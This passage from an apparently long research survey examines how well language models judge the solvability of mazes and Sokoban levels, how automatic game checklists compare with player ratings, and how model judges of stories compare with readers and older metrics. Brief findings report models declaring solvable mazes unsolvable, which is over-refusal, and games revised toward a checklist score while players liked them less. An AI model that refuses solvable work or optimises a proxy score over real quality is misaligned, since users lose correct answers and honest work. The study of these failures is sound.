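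The text format of a level also matters. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models on mazes written either as a grid of characters or as a list of connected pairs of tiles. When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of 5 × 5 mazes from the list and 34% from the grid, and 80% and 16% of 7 × 7 mazes. The format made little difference to GPT-5-mini, which did badly with both (30% and 32% on the smallest mazes). For the dungeon, such a list would contain 56 pairs, none of them linking the key's room to the rest of the map.

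Li and colleagues marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched the reference. Many of the mazes had more than one valid route, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been valid. All of the mazes had a solution, so the study can't show whether a model would notice that a maze had none.

### Rejecting a level for the wrong reason

On MazeBench's ten 20 × 20 mazes, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning solved four: all three unreachable mazes and one of the seven reachable ones. It judged playability correctly on those four and on three more, where it gave the right length for the shortest route but a wrong route. It ran out of space for its answer on two others and declared the last one, which has a 41-step route, unreachable.

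That last error suggests that the model sometimes answers "unreachable" only because it didn't find a route. If so, the three correct rejections are weak evidence, because a judge that rejects every maze it can't solve will also reject every maze that has no solution.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, provide a clearer example. They took solvable mazes, placed an obstacle at a junction that every route passes through, and confirmed by breadth-first search that no route was left. These are the results on their harder mazes:

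| Model | Solvable mazes solved | Unsolvable mazes recognized |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-R | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 86% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 65% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 80% |

Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, solved nothing but recognized more unsolvable mazes than Qwen3-4B did. It probably answered "unsolvable" most of the time. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the results on solvable levels.

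Training helped the larger of the two Qwen models. Peng and colleagues rewarded it for recognizing unsolvable problems and penalized it for calling a solvable one unsolvable. On the harder mazes, it then solved 66% of the solvable ones and recognized 89% of the unsolvable ones. The same training did not help the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on these mazes. When the training data contained no unsolvable problems, the penalty made models stop refusing altogether.

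Mazes are a fairly easy case. GPT-5.1 recognized only 12% of unsolvable Hitori puzzles, in which the player shades out repeated numbers. The three strongest models recognized between 21% and 43% of competition mathematics problems with a built-in contradiction.

### The models of autumn 2026

The best models now have little trouble with plain mazes of moderate size, but they still struggle with large mazes and puzzles with moving parts. In *MindTopo* (2026), Ge, Liu and colleagues showed models pictures of mazes and asked either which of several marked points connect to a target or which wall to remove to reconnect two points. GPT-6 Astra answered 99% of the easier questions correctly, and people scored 98% on mazes of the same type. On the harder questions, which used mazes of 12 × 12 to 24 × 24 tiles, the model scored 42%.

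GPT-6 Astra's score on the harder questions may understate its ability, because Ge and colleagues limited each answer to 2,048 tokens. In MazeBench, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning used about 2,100 tokens per maze and got 99 of 100 reachability verdicts right. In MindTopo, it answered only 5% of the easier questions correctly. The token limit could explain part of the drop, although MindTopo's questions also differ in that they require the exact set of connected points.

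Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, tested GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on mazes and Sokoban, with each level both as a picture and as text. When the models had to write out a full solution at once, they solved 82% to 99% of the mazes and 62% to 82% of the Sokoban levels. Text gave no consistent advantage, so reading the picture is no longer the main obstacle for these two models. (It can still cause trouble: on maze boards with flat colors and no grid lines, GPT-6.1 gave the right coordinates for a marked tile only 43% of the time.)

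The models did better at Sokoban when they saw the updated board after every few moves, but they still failed 13% to 19% of the levels. Of those 140 failures, 131 ended in a deadlock, a position from which the level can't be solved. Every level in the study was solvable at the start, so the researchers didn't test whether models can recognize an impossible one. But a model that pushes a box into a deadlock has failed to foresee that the next position is unsolvable, and a judge of Sokoban levels would have to recognize such positions.

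Keys and switches are also hard for models. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each tried 50 mazes without an explanation of what the objects do. Together they solved the maze in 18 of the 100 attempts, and neither solved any of the 35 mazes with a switch and a gate. The missing explanations may not fully account for these failures, because in a preliminary test with other models, a prompt that explained each mechanism led to 25 solutions in 45 attempts, compared with 27 without the explanation. However, these models were playing the mazes, which is a different task from judging them with the full rules and the whole map.

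### A judge that can run code

A judge that is allowed to write and run its own program doesn't have to trace a route in prose. A breadth-first search takes about twenty lines of code, finishes almost instantly on a map like the dungeon, and keeps an exact record of the tiles it has visited. The judge still has to get the rules right. A program that ignores the key and looks only for a route from the player to the door finds one in 12 moves and passes the broken dungeon. Word2World's A* check depended on the model in a similar way, since the model supplied the list of walkable tiles. Testing the program on a few levels with known answers, including a broken one, would expose many such mistakes.

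A search can also run out of time, in which case failing to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) shows that ruling out a solution can be much harder than checking one. Coding agents proposed railway puzzles with solutions, and a simulator confirmed that every solution works. Proving that no smaller solution exists usually required an exhaustive search. The researchers proved this for 987 of the 1,000 puzzles in one set, but for only 136 of the 200 in a harder one.

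A judge that can't run code can still write out its route for a fixed program to replay. This would have caught Claude Opus 4.6's route through the walls. But replaying can only check levels the judge says can be completed, because a judge that rejects a level has no route to give.

Researchers don't seem to have directly tested how well judges do with their own search programs. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) makes a related comparison of three ways to divide control between a model and an algorithm, using text mazes of up to 61 × 61 tiles. Every maze has a route to the goal, so the paper can't measure how often a judge passes a level that can't be completed.

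### Levels the judge didn't write

These studies measure whether models can trace a route through a level. None had a model judge levels it had written itself, so they provide no evidence about self-preference.

A model's own levels could also be harder for it to judge than other people's mazes. If it sealed off the room with the key because it misjudged which characters line up vertically, it may make the same mistake when it reads the level back. A study could test this by using a solver to identify levels that can't be completed, then comparing how often a judge passes its own with how often it passes similar ones by other models. A higher rate for its own levels could come from repeating the same mistakes as well as from favoritism.

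An older system comes closest to having a model judge whether its own level can be completed. In *MarioGPT* (2023), Sudhakaran, González-Duque and colleagues trained a small model based on GPT-2 to write Super Mario Bros. levels and draw the player's path through them. An A* agent could complete 88.4% of 250 levels. In those levels, the agent's path and the drawn path differed in height by 1.15 tiles on average, compared with 4.56 tiles in the levels it couldn't finish. The model drew paths through the unplayable levels too. Some of its paths barely accounted for gravity, perhaps because the solver that produced its training examples didn't either.

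## Does a game that passes the checks also satisfy players?

Players can finish a level and still find it boring. The repaired dungeon has a 24-move solution, so it is playable, but nobody knows whether it would be fun. Researchers have compared scores from programs and language models with ratings from people who have played the game, and the scores have mostly matched the ratings poorly. Language models do better on narrow questions, such as whether a game registers that the player has picked up a key.

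### Computed metrics and enjoyment

Researchers were comparing computed metrics with players' ratings well before language models could write levels. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Evaluation Metrics of Procedurally Generated Mario Levels* (Mariño, Reis and Lelis, 2015), 37 people each played one level from each of four generators and rated each level on seven-point scales. None of the four common metrics the researchers tested correlated with enjoyment. Even leniency, which adds points for helpful objects and subtracts points for enemies and gaps, correlated only weakly (0.20) with how easy players found the levels.

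Two of the generators had almost identical averages on all four metrics, yet players enjoyed one generator's levels significantly more. The preferred generator made the difficulty rise to a peak and then fall, while the other varied it at random. Leniency adds up a level's hazards regardless of their order, so both patterns can get the same score.

A simpler metric did better in *Understanding Mario* (Summerville, Mariño and colleagues, 2017), which tested 85 new metrics on short Mario levels that volunteers had rated. The number of enemies was the best predictor of enjoyment, with a rank correlation of 0.42, and had a correlation of 0.72 with difficulty. This may not hold for other levels, because the generator used in the study probably made levels harder mainly by adding enemies.

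Two of the volunteers rated 453 of the same levels, and their ratings correlated at 0.45 for enjoyment and 0.80 for difficulty. Summerville and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds for any metric, which would make counting enemies nearly as good as a metric can get, but the bounds are too low. Both volunteers' quirks lower the correlation between them, whereas only one person's quirks lower a metric's correlation with that person. If the two volunteers are equally reliable, a metric that captured everything their enjoyment ratings have in common would correlate with either volunteer's ratings at √0.45, or about 0.67, well above the 0.42 for counting enemies.

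Metrics based on the solution to a level haven't reliably predicted enjoyment either. In *Solution Path Heuristics for Predicting Difficulty and Enjoyment Ratings*, Biemer and Cooper (2024) had 143 people play levels of a small dungeon game and computed 11 metrics for each level, such as how close the A* path comes to enemies. They tried all 2,047 combinations of these metrics. The best one for difficulty had a smaller typical error than always guessing the average rating, but they found no combination that beat that guess for enjoyment. The enjoyment ratings may have varied too little to predict, since their median was 6 out of 7.

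Beukman and colleagues measured difficulty by how much of an A* search strays from the best route. On mazes labeled by the program that made them, this measure separated the two easiest categories from the rest but gave the three hardest similar scores. They suggested checking the measure against the time people take to finish a level.

Metrics also don't transfer easily from one kind of game to another. *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation* (Hervé and Salge, 2021) found that every metric borrowed from other games needed some adaptation. Counting enemies, for example, doesn't work in Minecraft because they roam. Some of the adapted measures, including the variety of blocks, were related to the scores human judges gave to generated villages.

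Records of play may help predict how players experience a level. Pedersen, Togelius and Yannakakis, in *Modeling Player Experience in Super Mario Bros*, combined features of the level with data on how each person played it. Across 480 sessions, their model predicted the challenge players reported with 78% accuracy and the frustration they reported with 89%. But a new level has no such data until somebody plays it.

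### What a checklist measures

The benchmark *AAAWorld*, from November 2026, allows a much larger comparison of a language model's scores with player ratings. In each task, a model must make an original 3D browser game with the same core mechanics as a named commercial game. Players read about the commercial game, watched a video of it and then played the generated version without knowing which model had made it. They rated how close it came to the original's quality on a scale from 0 to 100. Each of the 979 playable versions received at least ten ratings. Half the sessions lasted 73 seconds or less, so the ratings mostly reflect first impressions.

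The benchmark's automatic score, Auto, comes from an agent running GPT-6 Astra, which tries out each game and fills in the 41-item checklist described earlier. Auto is partly a conventional metric and partly a model's judgment, because the items and their points are fixed but the model decides how to test each item and how many points the game has earned.

Most of the items are technical. Of the 100 points, 40 are for loading, displaying a picture and getting into the game, and another 20 are for responding to the keyboard, mouse or touch. Only 18 are for giving correct feedback on the rules and having a working start, end and restart. No item covers whether the game is enjoyable or attractive.

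The rank correlation between Auto scores and player ratings was 0.174 across all 979 versions (95% interval 0.09 to 0.26) and 0.025 among the 715 versions with an Auto score of at least 80. Auto scores averaged 84.8 and player ratings 39.9, but this gap is less informative than the correlation, because a game can do everything on the checklist and still fall far short of a commercial release.

Part of this drop is due to range restriction. Leaving out the low-scoring games reduces the variation in Auto, while everything else that affects the ratings varies about as much as before. The correlation then falls even if a one-point difference in Auto still predicts the same difference in ratings. If the relationship were equally strong at all levels, and Auto and the ratings roughly followed bell curves, removing the bottom 27% of games would lower the correlation from 0.174 to about 0.13. The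 actual correlation is lower, and the upper end of its 95% interval is only 0.12, so Auto probably does become less informative near the top of the scale.

Auto is more useful for catching broken games. The correlations leave out 31 games that failed one of the six initial conditions, since players never rated them. The results for the easiest set of tasks, where eight models each made 30 games, show how much these failures matter. The averages in the table cover only the games that passed:

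| Model | Games that passed | Auto score | Player rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 82 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 87 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 | 69 | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 74 | 37 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 | 75 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 25 | 73 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29 | 74 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 21 | 73 | 20 |

Working games by DeepSeek V4-Flash and Fable 5.1 have almost the same average Auto score, yet players rated Fable's nearly twice as high. When failed games count as zero on both measures, as they do in the published averages, the Auto and player rankings of the eight models are similar, with a rho of 0.81. When failed games are excluded, rho drops to 0.45. Both figures are rough because there are only eight models, but they suggest that much of the agreement comes from detecting games that don't work.

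The players' detailed grades help explain the weak correlation. Players gave each game an overall rating and also graded its stability, gameplay, visual quality and feedback to their actions. Among versions of the same game, gameplay had the most weight in the overall rating and stability had the least. Once a game runs reasonably well, its quality depends mainly on things the checklist barely covers. In a separate experiment, revising games with guidance from Auto reports raised their Auto scores but lowered the players' ratings.

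### How reliable are the players?

Players' ratings are noisy, which limits how well any score can match them. *AAAWorld* reports a reliability of 0.727 for averages of about 12 ratings. About 73% of the variation in these averages comes from differences between the games, and the rest depends on who happened to rate them. A perfect judge's scores would correlate with such averages at about √0.727, or 0.85, so noise in the ratings can't explain why Auto's correlation is only 0.174.

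Individual ratings are much noisier. The reliability of a single rating, calculated from the published figure, is only about 0.18. One player's rating should therefore correlate with the average of eleven others at about 0.36. A judge that agreed with the average rating no better than this could still be useful if it were much cheaper than another player.

### Judging from recordings

*AAAWorld* also tested language models as more conventional judges. Each judge received 16 frames from a recording of a person playing and gave the game an overall score. GPT-6 Astra and the smaller open model Qwen3.5-35B had no special training for the task, while a third judge, GRA-35B, was trained on player ratings. The table shows their results on versions of 25 games that were not in the training data. The last column shows how often each judge preferred the version that people rated higher, counting only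 pairs of versions of the same game whose human ratings clearly differed.

| Judge | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 0.380 | 30.5 | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, untrained | 0.381 | 24.8 | 76% |
| GRA-35B, trained on ratings | 0.383 | 7.5 | 77% |

Training corrected the scale of the scores but left the ranking almost unchanged. On a separate development set, the trained judge ranked games better than the untrained Qwen model (0.401 against 0.291). But developers often use such sets to choose between versions of a model, so the test results are more trustworthy.

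The trained judge would therefore help decide whether a game is good enough, but would help little in picking the best of several. If Astra's scores are consistently too high, subtracting a constant from all of them might provide much of the same benefit.

The error of 7.5 points is also less impressive than it sounds. For Astra's first versions of 15 of the games, the published results imply that players' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 9 to 11 points. Guessing the overall average for each of these games would be off by roughly 7 to 8.5 points. Ratings in the test set probably vary more because it includes work by several generators, so the trained judge may well beat a constant guess there, but perhaps not by much.

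All three judges ranked the games about as well as one more player might be expected to. This comparison is approximate because the test used ratings corrected for each player's leniency.

Astra's correlation with players was also about twice as high here as when it used the checklist. The two figures come from different sets of games, so the difference may not be entirely due to the method. Still, a model's overall impression of a game seems to predict players' opinions at least as well as the total from 41 technical checks.

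These judges had the advantage of scoring recordings of a person playing. When the untrained Qwen3.5-35B played the games itself and scored its own recordings, its rank correlation fell to 0.218 and it got 54% of the pairs right, where chance is 50%. A smaller model trained for both playing and judging reached 0.322 and 70%. The researchers didn't test Astra this way because of the cost.

### A judge that didn't favor itself

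Astra was one of the generators as well as the model behind Auto, so it could have favored its own games. On two of the three main sets of tasks, it did the opposite:

| Set of tasks | Auto: Astra | Auto: Opus 5.5 | Players: Astra | Players: Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 82.0 | 86.8 | 46.6 | 40.9 |
| Medium | 77.2 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 39.0 |
| Hard | 87.6 | 83.7 | 42.7 | 40.4 |

On the Easy and Medium sets, Opus 5.5 scored higher on Astra's checklist, but players clearly preferred Astra's games. On the Hard set, Astra scored higher on Auto and players also preferred its games, but their preference wasn't statistically significant. Most of Astra's lead in Auto on that set comes from two Opus 5.5 games that failed the initial conditions and counted as zero. Without them, Opus 5.5 would average 87.2.

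This is good evidence against strong self-preference in this setup. It is weaker evidence about judges in general, because a model has little room to favor its own style when it only has to report checklist items such as whether a page loads or a key does anything. The same model might behave differently if it gave games an overall score for quality.

### Agreement on narrower questions

Judges agree with people more often when the question is specific. In *GameGen-Verifier*, Jia, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether 100 generated games did what their written descriptions required. Their system breaks each description into small tests, each with a starting situation, a short series of actions and an expected result. For the example dungeon, a test might place the player next to the key, move one step and check that the game registers the key.

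Because the system has the game's code, it can create each situation by setting the relevant values instead of playing to that point. For instance, it can put the player in front of the final boss. A language model then judges the result from screenshots and logs, with help from programmed checks where possible.

Three experts also played each game and marked the requirements it failed to meet. A requirement counted as failed if at least two of them marked it. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the system agreed with the experts on 92.2% of the requirements. An agent that had to check the requirements by playing the game agreed with them on 58.8%, mainly because it confirmed fewer than half of the features that worked.

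The 92.2% is less impressive than it looks because a judge that passed everything would have scored about 81%, the share of requirements that the published figures imply were met. The figures also imply that the system accepted about 41% of the features that the experts had found faulty. The agent that played the games accepted about 7% of them. Jia and colleagues designed their system to pass any requirement for which no test fails, so it misses faults that its tests don't cover. It accepted every working feature and took about seven minutes per game, compared with two hours for the agent. But the agent would be safer for someone mainly concerned about false passes.

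Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 100 games and was also the underlying model in one version of the system. In that role it accepted about half of the faulty features, a higher share than GPT-5.4 did. This doesn't look like self-preference, though, because Kimi 2.6 wrote none of the games and, judging by its figures, accepted at least as high a share.

Judges can also recognize specific events in recordings. *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) introduced PlaySuite, which measures how far AI agents get in more than 5,000 games made by people. A small model watches each recording and reports visible events, such as a rising score or a new area. A fixed rule then turns these events into one of five levels of progress, from none to completed. The model is instructed not to rate quality or skill.

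The researchers compared this judge with six people on 60 videos. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of raters. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.624 for the six people and 0.605 with the judge added as a seventh rater. The drop is small partly because most pairs of raters in the larger group are still two people. A rough calculation puts the judge's agreement with the people at about 0.56.

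The judge was also within one level of a human rating 90.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for two human raters. This is a lenient standard when there are only five levels. Most agents made little progress, so a judge that always answered "minimal" would probably do well. Three other models used as judges scored between 77% and 92%.

Both studies tested whether something happened, which two people who see the same recording can usually agree on. Neither study surveyed people about whether they liked the game.

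### Predicting whether a game will be fun

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* compares how people and models judge whether games are fun. More than 450 people read the rules of unfamiliar two-player board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe. Without playing, they estimated either how a game would turn out or how much fun it would be. About 20 people answered each question for each of the 121 games. The models, which date from 2025 or earlier, received the same instructions.

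Models matched people's ratings of fun poorly when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning improved the match, but more advanced models weren't consistently closer to people's ratings. The models also reasoned much less about fun than about a game's likely outcome, even though fun is the vaguer question. Where their reasoning was visible, they nearly always mentioned how challenging a game would be, but how often they mentioned balance ranged from 48% to 86%. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from different ideas about what makes a game fun.

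When estimating a game's likely outcome, OpenAI's GPT-5 came closer than its earlier model o3 to the results of perfect play, but o3's estimates were more like those of the human participants. The researchers could get o3 to reason more like a perfect player by changing its instructions, but had more trouble getting GPT-5 to reason like a beginner. This could matter when a model judges new games, because a game that is fair between experts may feel lopsided to beginners.

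## Do a model's scores for stories match those of readers and of older text metrics?

No program can check whether a story is good, so researchers compare an automatic judge's scores with readers' ratings, although readers often disagree with one another. Language models have usually predicted these ratings better than older text metrics have. Their scores often distinguish a strong story generator from a weak one but are much less reliable for single stories. They tend to match readers' ratings better on how detailed a story is than on how surprising or attractive it is.

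### What the older metrics compute

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore score a text by how closely it resembles a human-written reference. This makes sense for translation, where good translations of a sentence have much in common, but not for stories.

These metrics can even reward a story that makes no sense. Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026), in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, had models rewrite the endings of five-sentence stories after one event had changed. In one story, Kimmy flies to Paris with her classmates, and the change is that the plane crashes and kills everyone on board. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on human-written endings simply kept the old ending, in which the group goes shopping and Kimmy is very excited. People reuse much of the original wording when they rewrite an ending, so copying it earns a high score. This version averaged 0.81 on BLEU, while one trained on a judge's scores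 averaged 0.09. Yet a reader who didn't know which version had written which story preferred the second one's stories 72% of the time. (The reader was one of the researchers and compared only 50 pairs.)

Other metrics don't need a reference. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The model gives each of the N tokens a probability p, based on the tokens before it, and the formula is:

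perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

A perplexity of 7 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. A story may have a high perplexity because it is surprising or because it is confused.

The Creativity Index checks a text for phrases that also appear in a huge collection of web text. The more words fall outside those phrases, the higher the score. The index compares only wording, so a story with an overused plot counts as original if its phrasing is new.

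Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested perplexity and the Creativity Index on 150 film plots by people and 150 by language models. Perplexity barely distinguished the two groups, with averages of 7.0 and 7.4 and a standard deviation of about 4 in each. The Creativity Index separated them better, with scores of 0.72 for people and 0.53 for models, but the gap depends on the settings. With one collection of reference texts, it shrank from 0.18 to 0.05 when the researchers averaged over phrase lengths from 5 to 11 words instead of using only five-word phrases.

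### A thousand stories and four judges

*Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) compared language-model judges with older metrics on 1,056 short stories. People and early models such as GPT-2 had written the stories in response to prompts from a Reddit writing forum. Three people had rated each story from 1 to 5 on relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity.

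The four judges were Beluga-13B, Llama-13B, Mistral-7B and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), all long out of date. Each judge rated every story three times per criterion under each of four prompts. The first prompt asked only for a rating, and the second also asked for an explanation. The third added the detailed guidelines the human raters used, and the fourth instead added a human-written story for comparison.

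The table shows the average Kendall correlations with human ratings for the first prompt:

| Measure | Single stories | Story generators |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga-13B | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Llama-13B | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Best older metric | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Only two of the four judges beat the best older metric at ranking generators. Even Beluga's lead wasn't statistically significant, because the data covered only about ten generators. Beluga came close to the 0.73 that individual human raters averaged, though that figure is slightly inflated because each rater's scores were included in the average they were compared with.

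On single stories, Beluga significantly outperformed many of the older metrics, but its agreement with people was still weak. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.25 means that the judge and the human raters ranked about five out of every eight pairs of stories in the same order, compared with four expected by chance.

Random variation in the judge's scores can't explain this result. Beluga's repeated ratings were very consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.80 to 0.93 depending on the criterion, compared with 0.28 to 0.56 for the three human raters.

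Asking for an explanation made little difference to agreement on single stories, and adding the guidelines lowered agreement. With the guidelines, Beluga also gave no explanation for 40% of its ratings. People checked 100 of the explanations it gave and found unsupported claims about the story in 31% of them.

### Good at ranking generators, poor at ranking stories

Averaging hides errors on single stories. In this made-up example, readers and a judge score four stories by each of three generators out of 100, with the stories in the same order in both columns:

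| Generator | Readers' scores | Average | Judge's scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22, 34, 46, 58 | 40 | 46, 22, 58, 34 | 40 |
| B | 32, 44, 56, 68 | 50 | 56, 32, 68, 44 | 50 |
| C | 42, 54, 66, 78 | 60 | 66, 42, 78, 54 | 60 |

The averages match exactly, so system-level agreement is perfect, with a Kendall's tau of 1. The twelve stories form 66 pairs. The judge and the readers order 39 of these pairs the same way and 27 differently, so item-level tau is only (39 − 27) / 66, or about 0.18.

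Even that small correlation comes entirely from differences between the generators. Among the four stories by any one generator, the judge orders three of the six pairs correctly, which is no better than chance. This judge could help someone choose a generator, but not pick the best of generator A's four stories.

Real studies average over many more stories. With about a hundred stories per generator, as in the data Chhun and colleagues used, random errors in the averages are about a tenth as large as those on single stories. But a judge that overrates every story from one generator will still overrate that generator's average.

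A judge might also recognize a generator's style and give all its stories about the same score. Narayanan's results for news summaries hint at this. Differences between the systems that wrote the summaries accounted for about 40% of the variation in the largest judge's scores and 27% of the variation in the experts'. Noise in the experts' ratings may explain some of this gap.

Studies that report only overall agreement can't show whether a judge is reliable on individual stories. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), people preferred stories from the researchers' new method in 88% of cases with one model and 76% with another. GPT-4o, as judge, also preferred the new method. The researchers didn't collect human ratings on separate criteria such as creativity or coherence.

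### Beluga and Mistral score their own stories

Chhun and colleagues also had Beluga-13B and Mistral-7B score stories by five newer models, including the two judges, and neither judge clearly rated its own stories highest. Beluga gave its own stories an average of 3.84 out of 5, the lowest of the five, and gave Llama-30B's stories the highest, 4.08. Mistral gave its own stories 3.92, almost the same as the 3.93 it gave its top-rated model, Platypus2-70B.

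Both judges rated all five models above the human writers, whose stories averaged 3.42 from Beluga and 3.46 from Mistral. The judges may have scored the models too high, but nobody collected human ratings of the new stories to check this. The researchers relied on the judges because both had ranked the older generators well. But those generators differed widely in quality, with average scores from Beluga of 1.49 for one of them and 2.63 for GPT-2. The five newer models were all within 0.24 points of each other, and the judges may be less reliable when differences are that small.

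### Two studies from 2026

Two newer studies seem to contradict each other. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) reported poor agreement between readers and a model judge, Llama 3.3 70B. The study used 100 human-written stories from the same Reddit forum and 100 stories by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities. Llama scored each quality in a separate conversation.

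For the human-written stories, the Kendall correlation between the judge's scores and readers' scores was 0.31 for elaboration (how richly the story develops its details), 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The older metrics did no better, with most of their correlations with readers' ratings between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with readers' ratings of creativity.

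In a January 2026 study, Liu and colleagues got better results with Gemini 3 Flash. Three annotators rated 200 retellings, 50 written by people and 150 by three small models. They judged whether each retelling was logical and complete and whether its events were connected. They also marked stages of the plot, such as a disruption and an attempt to deal with it, and the number of different stages determined a fourth score.

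On average across the four criteria, Gemini's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.44 with the median of the three annotators' scores. Each annotator's scores correlated with the median of the other two at 0.40 on average. Gemini's higher figure doesn't show that it agreed with the annotators better than a person would, because a median of three ratings is less noisy than a median of two. A rough calculation suggests that another human annotator would also have reached about 0.44 against the median of all three.

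Gemini probably did better than the older metrics too. An overall score based on its ratings had an average correlation of 0.30 with human ratings, compared with 0.17 for BERTScore, but the two figures seem to come from different sets of ratings.

### Why the results differ

Some of the difference is due to the statistics. Kendall's tau is usually smaller than Spearman's rho for the same data. If scores follow bell curves and have no ties, a tau of 0.31 corresponds to a rho of about 0.45. Ties narrow this gap, but Llama's agreement with readers on elaboration may still have been nearly as good as Gemini's average. Its result for surprise is close to zero on either measure.

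The criteria probably matter more. Llama did much better on elaboration than on surprise, and Gemini's correlations ranged from 0.34 for whether a retelling was logical to 0.52 for whether it was complete. Logic may sound like the most clear-cut criterion, but the annotators also agreed least about it. In one story, Evan forgets his money and then looks around the store for something he can afford. Two annotators found this logical, and the third called it impossible. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, found similar differences between criteria with more judges. Seven models, including GPT-5, scored 200 short literary texts in Persian, many only a sentence long, that five people had also rated. The table shows the average Spearman correlation across the seven judges:

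| Criterion | Texts by people | Texts by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Overall creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The judges did worst on emotion and attractiveness. Using several judges together or having them debate their scores didn't consistently help.

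A simple program matched the human ratings of elaboration more closely than the judges did. It counted the different words in a text, leaving out common ones such as "the", and its counts had a correlation of 0.67 with the ratings. The definition of elaboration included a rich vocabulary, so the count measured part of what the raters were looking for. A program can therefore beat a language model when a criterion is close to something the program can count.

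The table also suggests that who wrote a text affects agreement on some criteria. Agreement on overall creativity was lower for the GPT-3.5 texts, while agreement on originality and elaboration differed little. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the annotators rated the human-written retellings higher than the models' on every criterion. Part of Gemini's correlation could therefore come just from telling the two groups apart, as in the example with three generators.

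Llama 3.3 also gave nearly every story a high score. For overall creativity, the human-written stories averaged 4.90 out of 5, and the machine-written ones all received a 5, so the scores can't be used to rank the machine-written stories. But this bunching near the top can't explain why the judge did better on some criteria than others. Among the human-written stories, elaboration scores averaged 4.86 and agreed best with readers' ratings, while scores for usefulness, meaning how well a story answers its prompt, averaged only 3.53 and didn't correlate significantly with readers' ratings.

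Noise in the readers' ratings also limits how high the correlations can be. Tutone and colleagues had only about 2.2 ratings per story. If their readers agreed about surprise as poorly as the three raters in Chhun and colleagues' study, even a perfect judge would reach a tau of only about 0.3. With 100 stories, a result of 0.01 is still compatible with a weak relationship. Also, 91% of the participants were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in Italian. The annotators who rated the retellings were members of the research team, so they may have understood the criteria unusually well.

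The judges also differed, and Gemini 3 Flash is about a year newer than Llama 3.3. A newer model might do better on surprise, but the results for attractiveness were weak even with GPT-5 among the judges, which suggests that a more capable model won't necessarily solve the problem.

### Do judges prefer machine-written stories?

Readers in the August 2026 study rated human- and machine-written stories about equally creative, with averages of 3.16 and 3.27. Llama 3.3 scored the machine-written stories significantly higher on all eleven criteria. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama 3.3 didn't write any of the stories, so the result is better evidence that the model favors machine-written text in general.

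Other judges don't always have this preference. Lu and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave human-written film plots an average of 2.69 out of 5 and machine-written plots 2.02. However, using a cut-off of 4 for both logic and originality to find creative plots would have excluded all but three of the 150 human-written plots, along with all the machine-written ones. The researchers labeled the human plots creative and the machine plots uncreative as groups, so the study can't show whether readers would have liked the three plots that passed.

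Expert readers may also judge machine-written stories differently from the volunteers. In 2023, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues developed a test in which experts judge creative writing, based on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that stories by language models were three to ten times less likely to pass the experts' evaluation than stories by professional authors. Chhun and colleagues report that when models replaced the experts as judges, their verdicts did not correlate positively with the experts'. Those models are now several generations old.

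A more capable judge may agree more with one group of readers but not with another. Narayanan tried six sizes of the same model as judges of the news summaries. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053.

### Judges trained on readers' preferences

Training a judge on readers' choices can improve its agreement with them. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit votes to build pairs of human-written stories in which one was clearly more popular. The more popular story was always the newer one, so it hadn't won just by being online longer. *LitBench* also balanced the stories' lengths, because otherwise the longer story would have won about 65% of the time.

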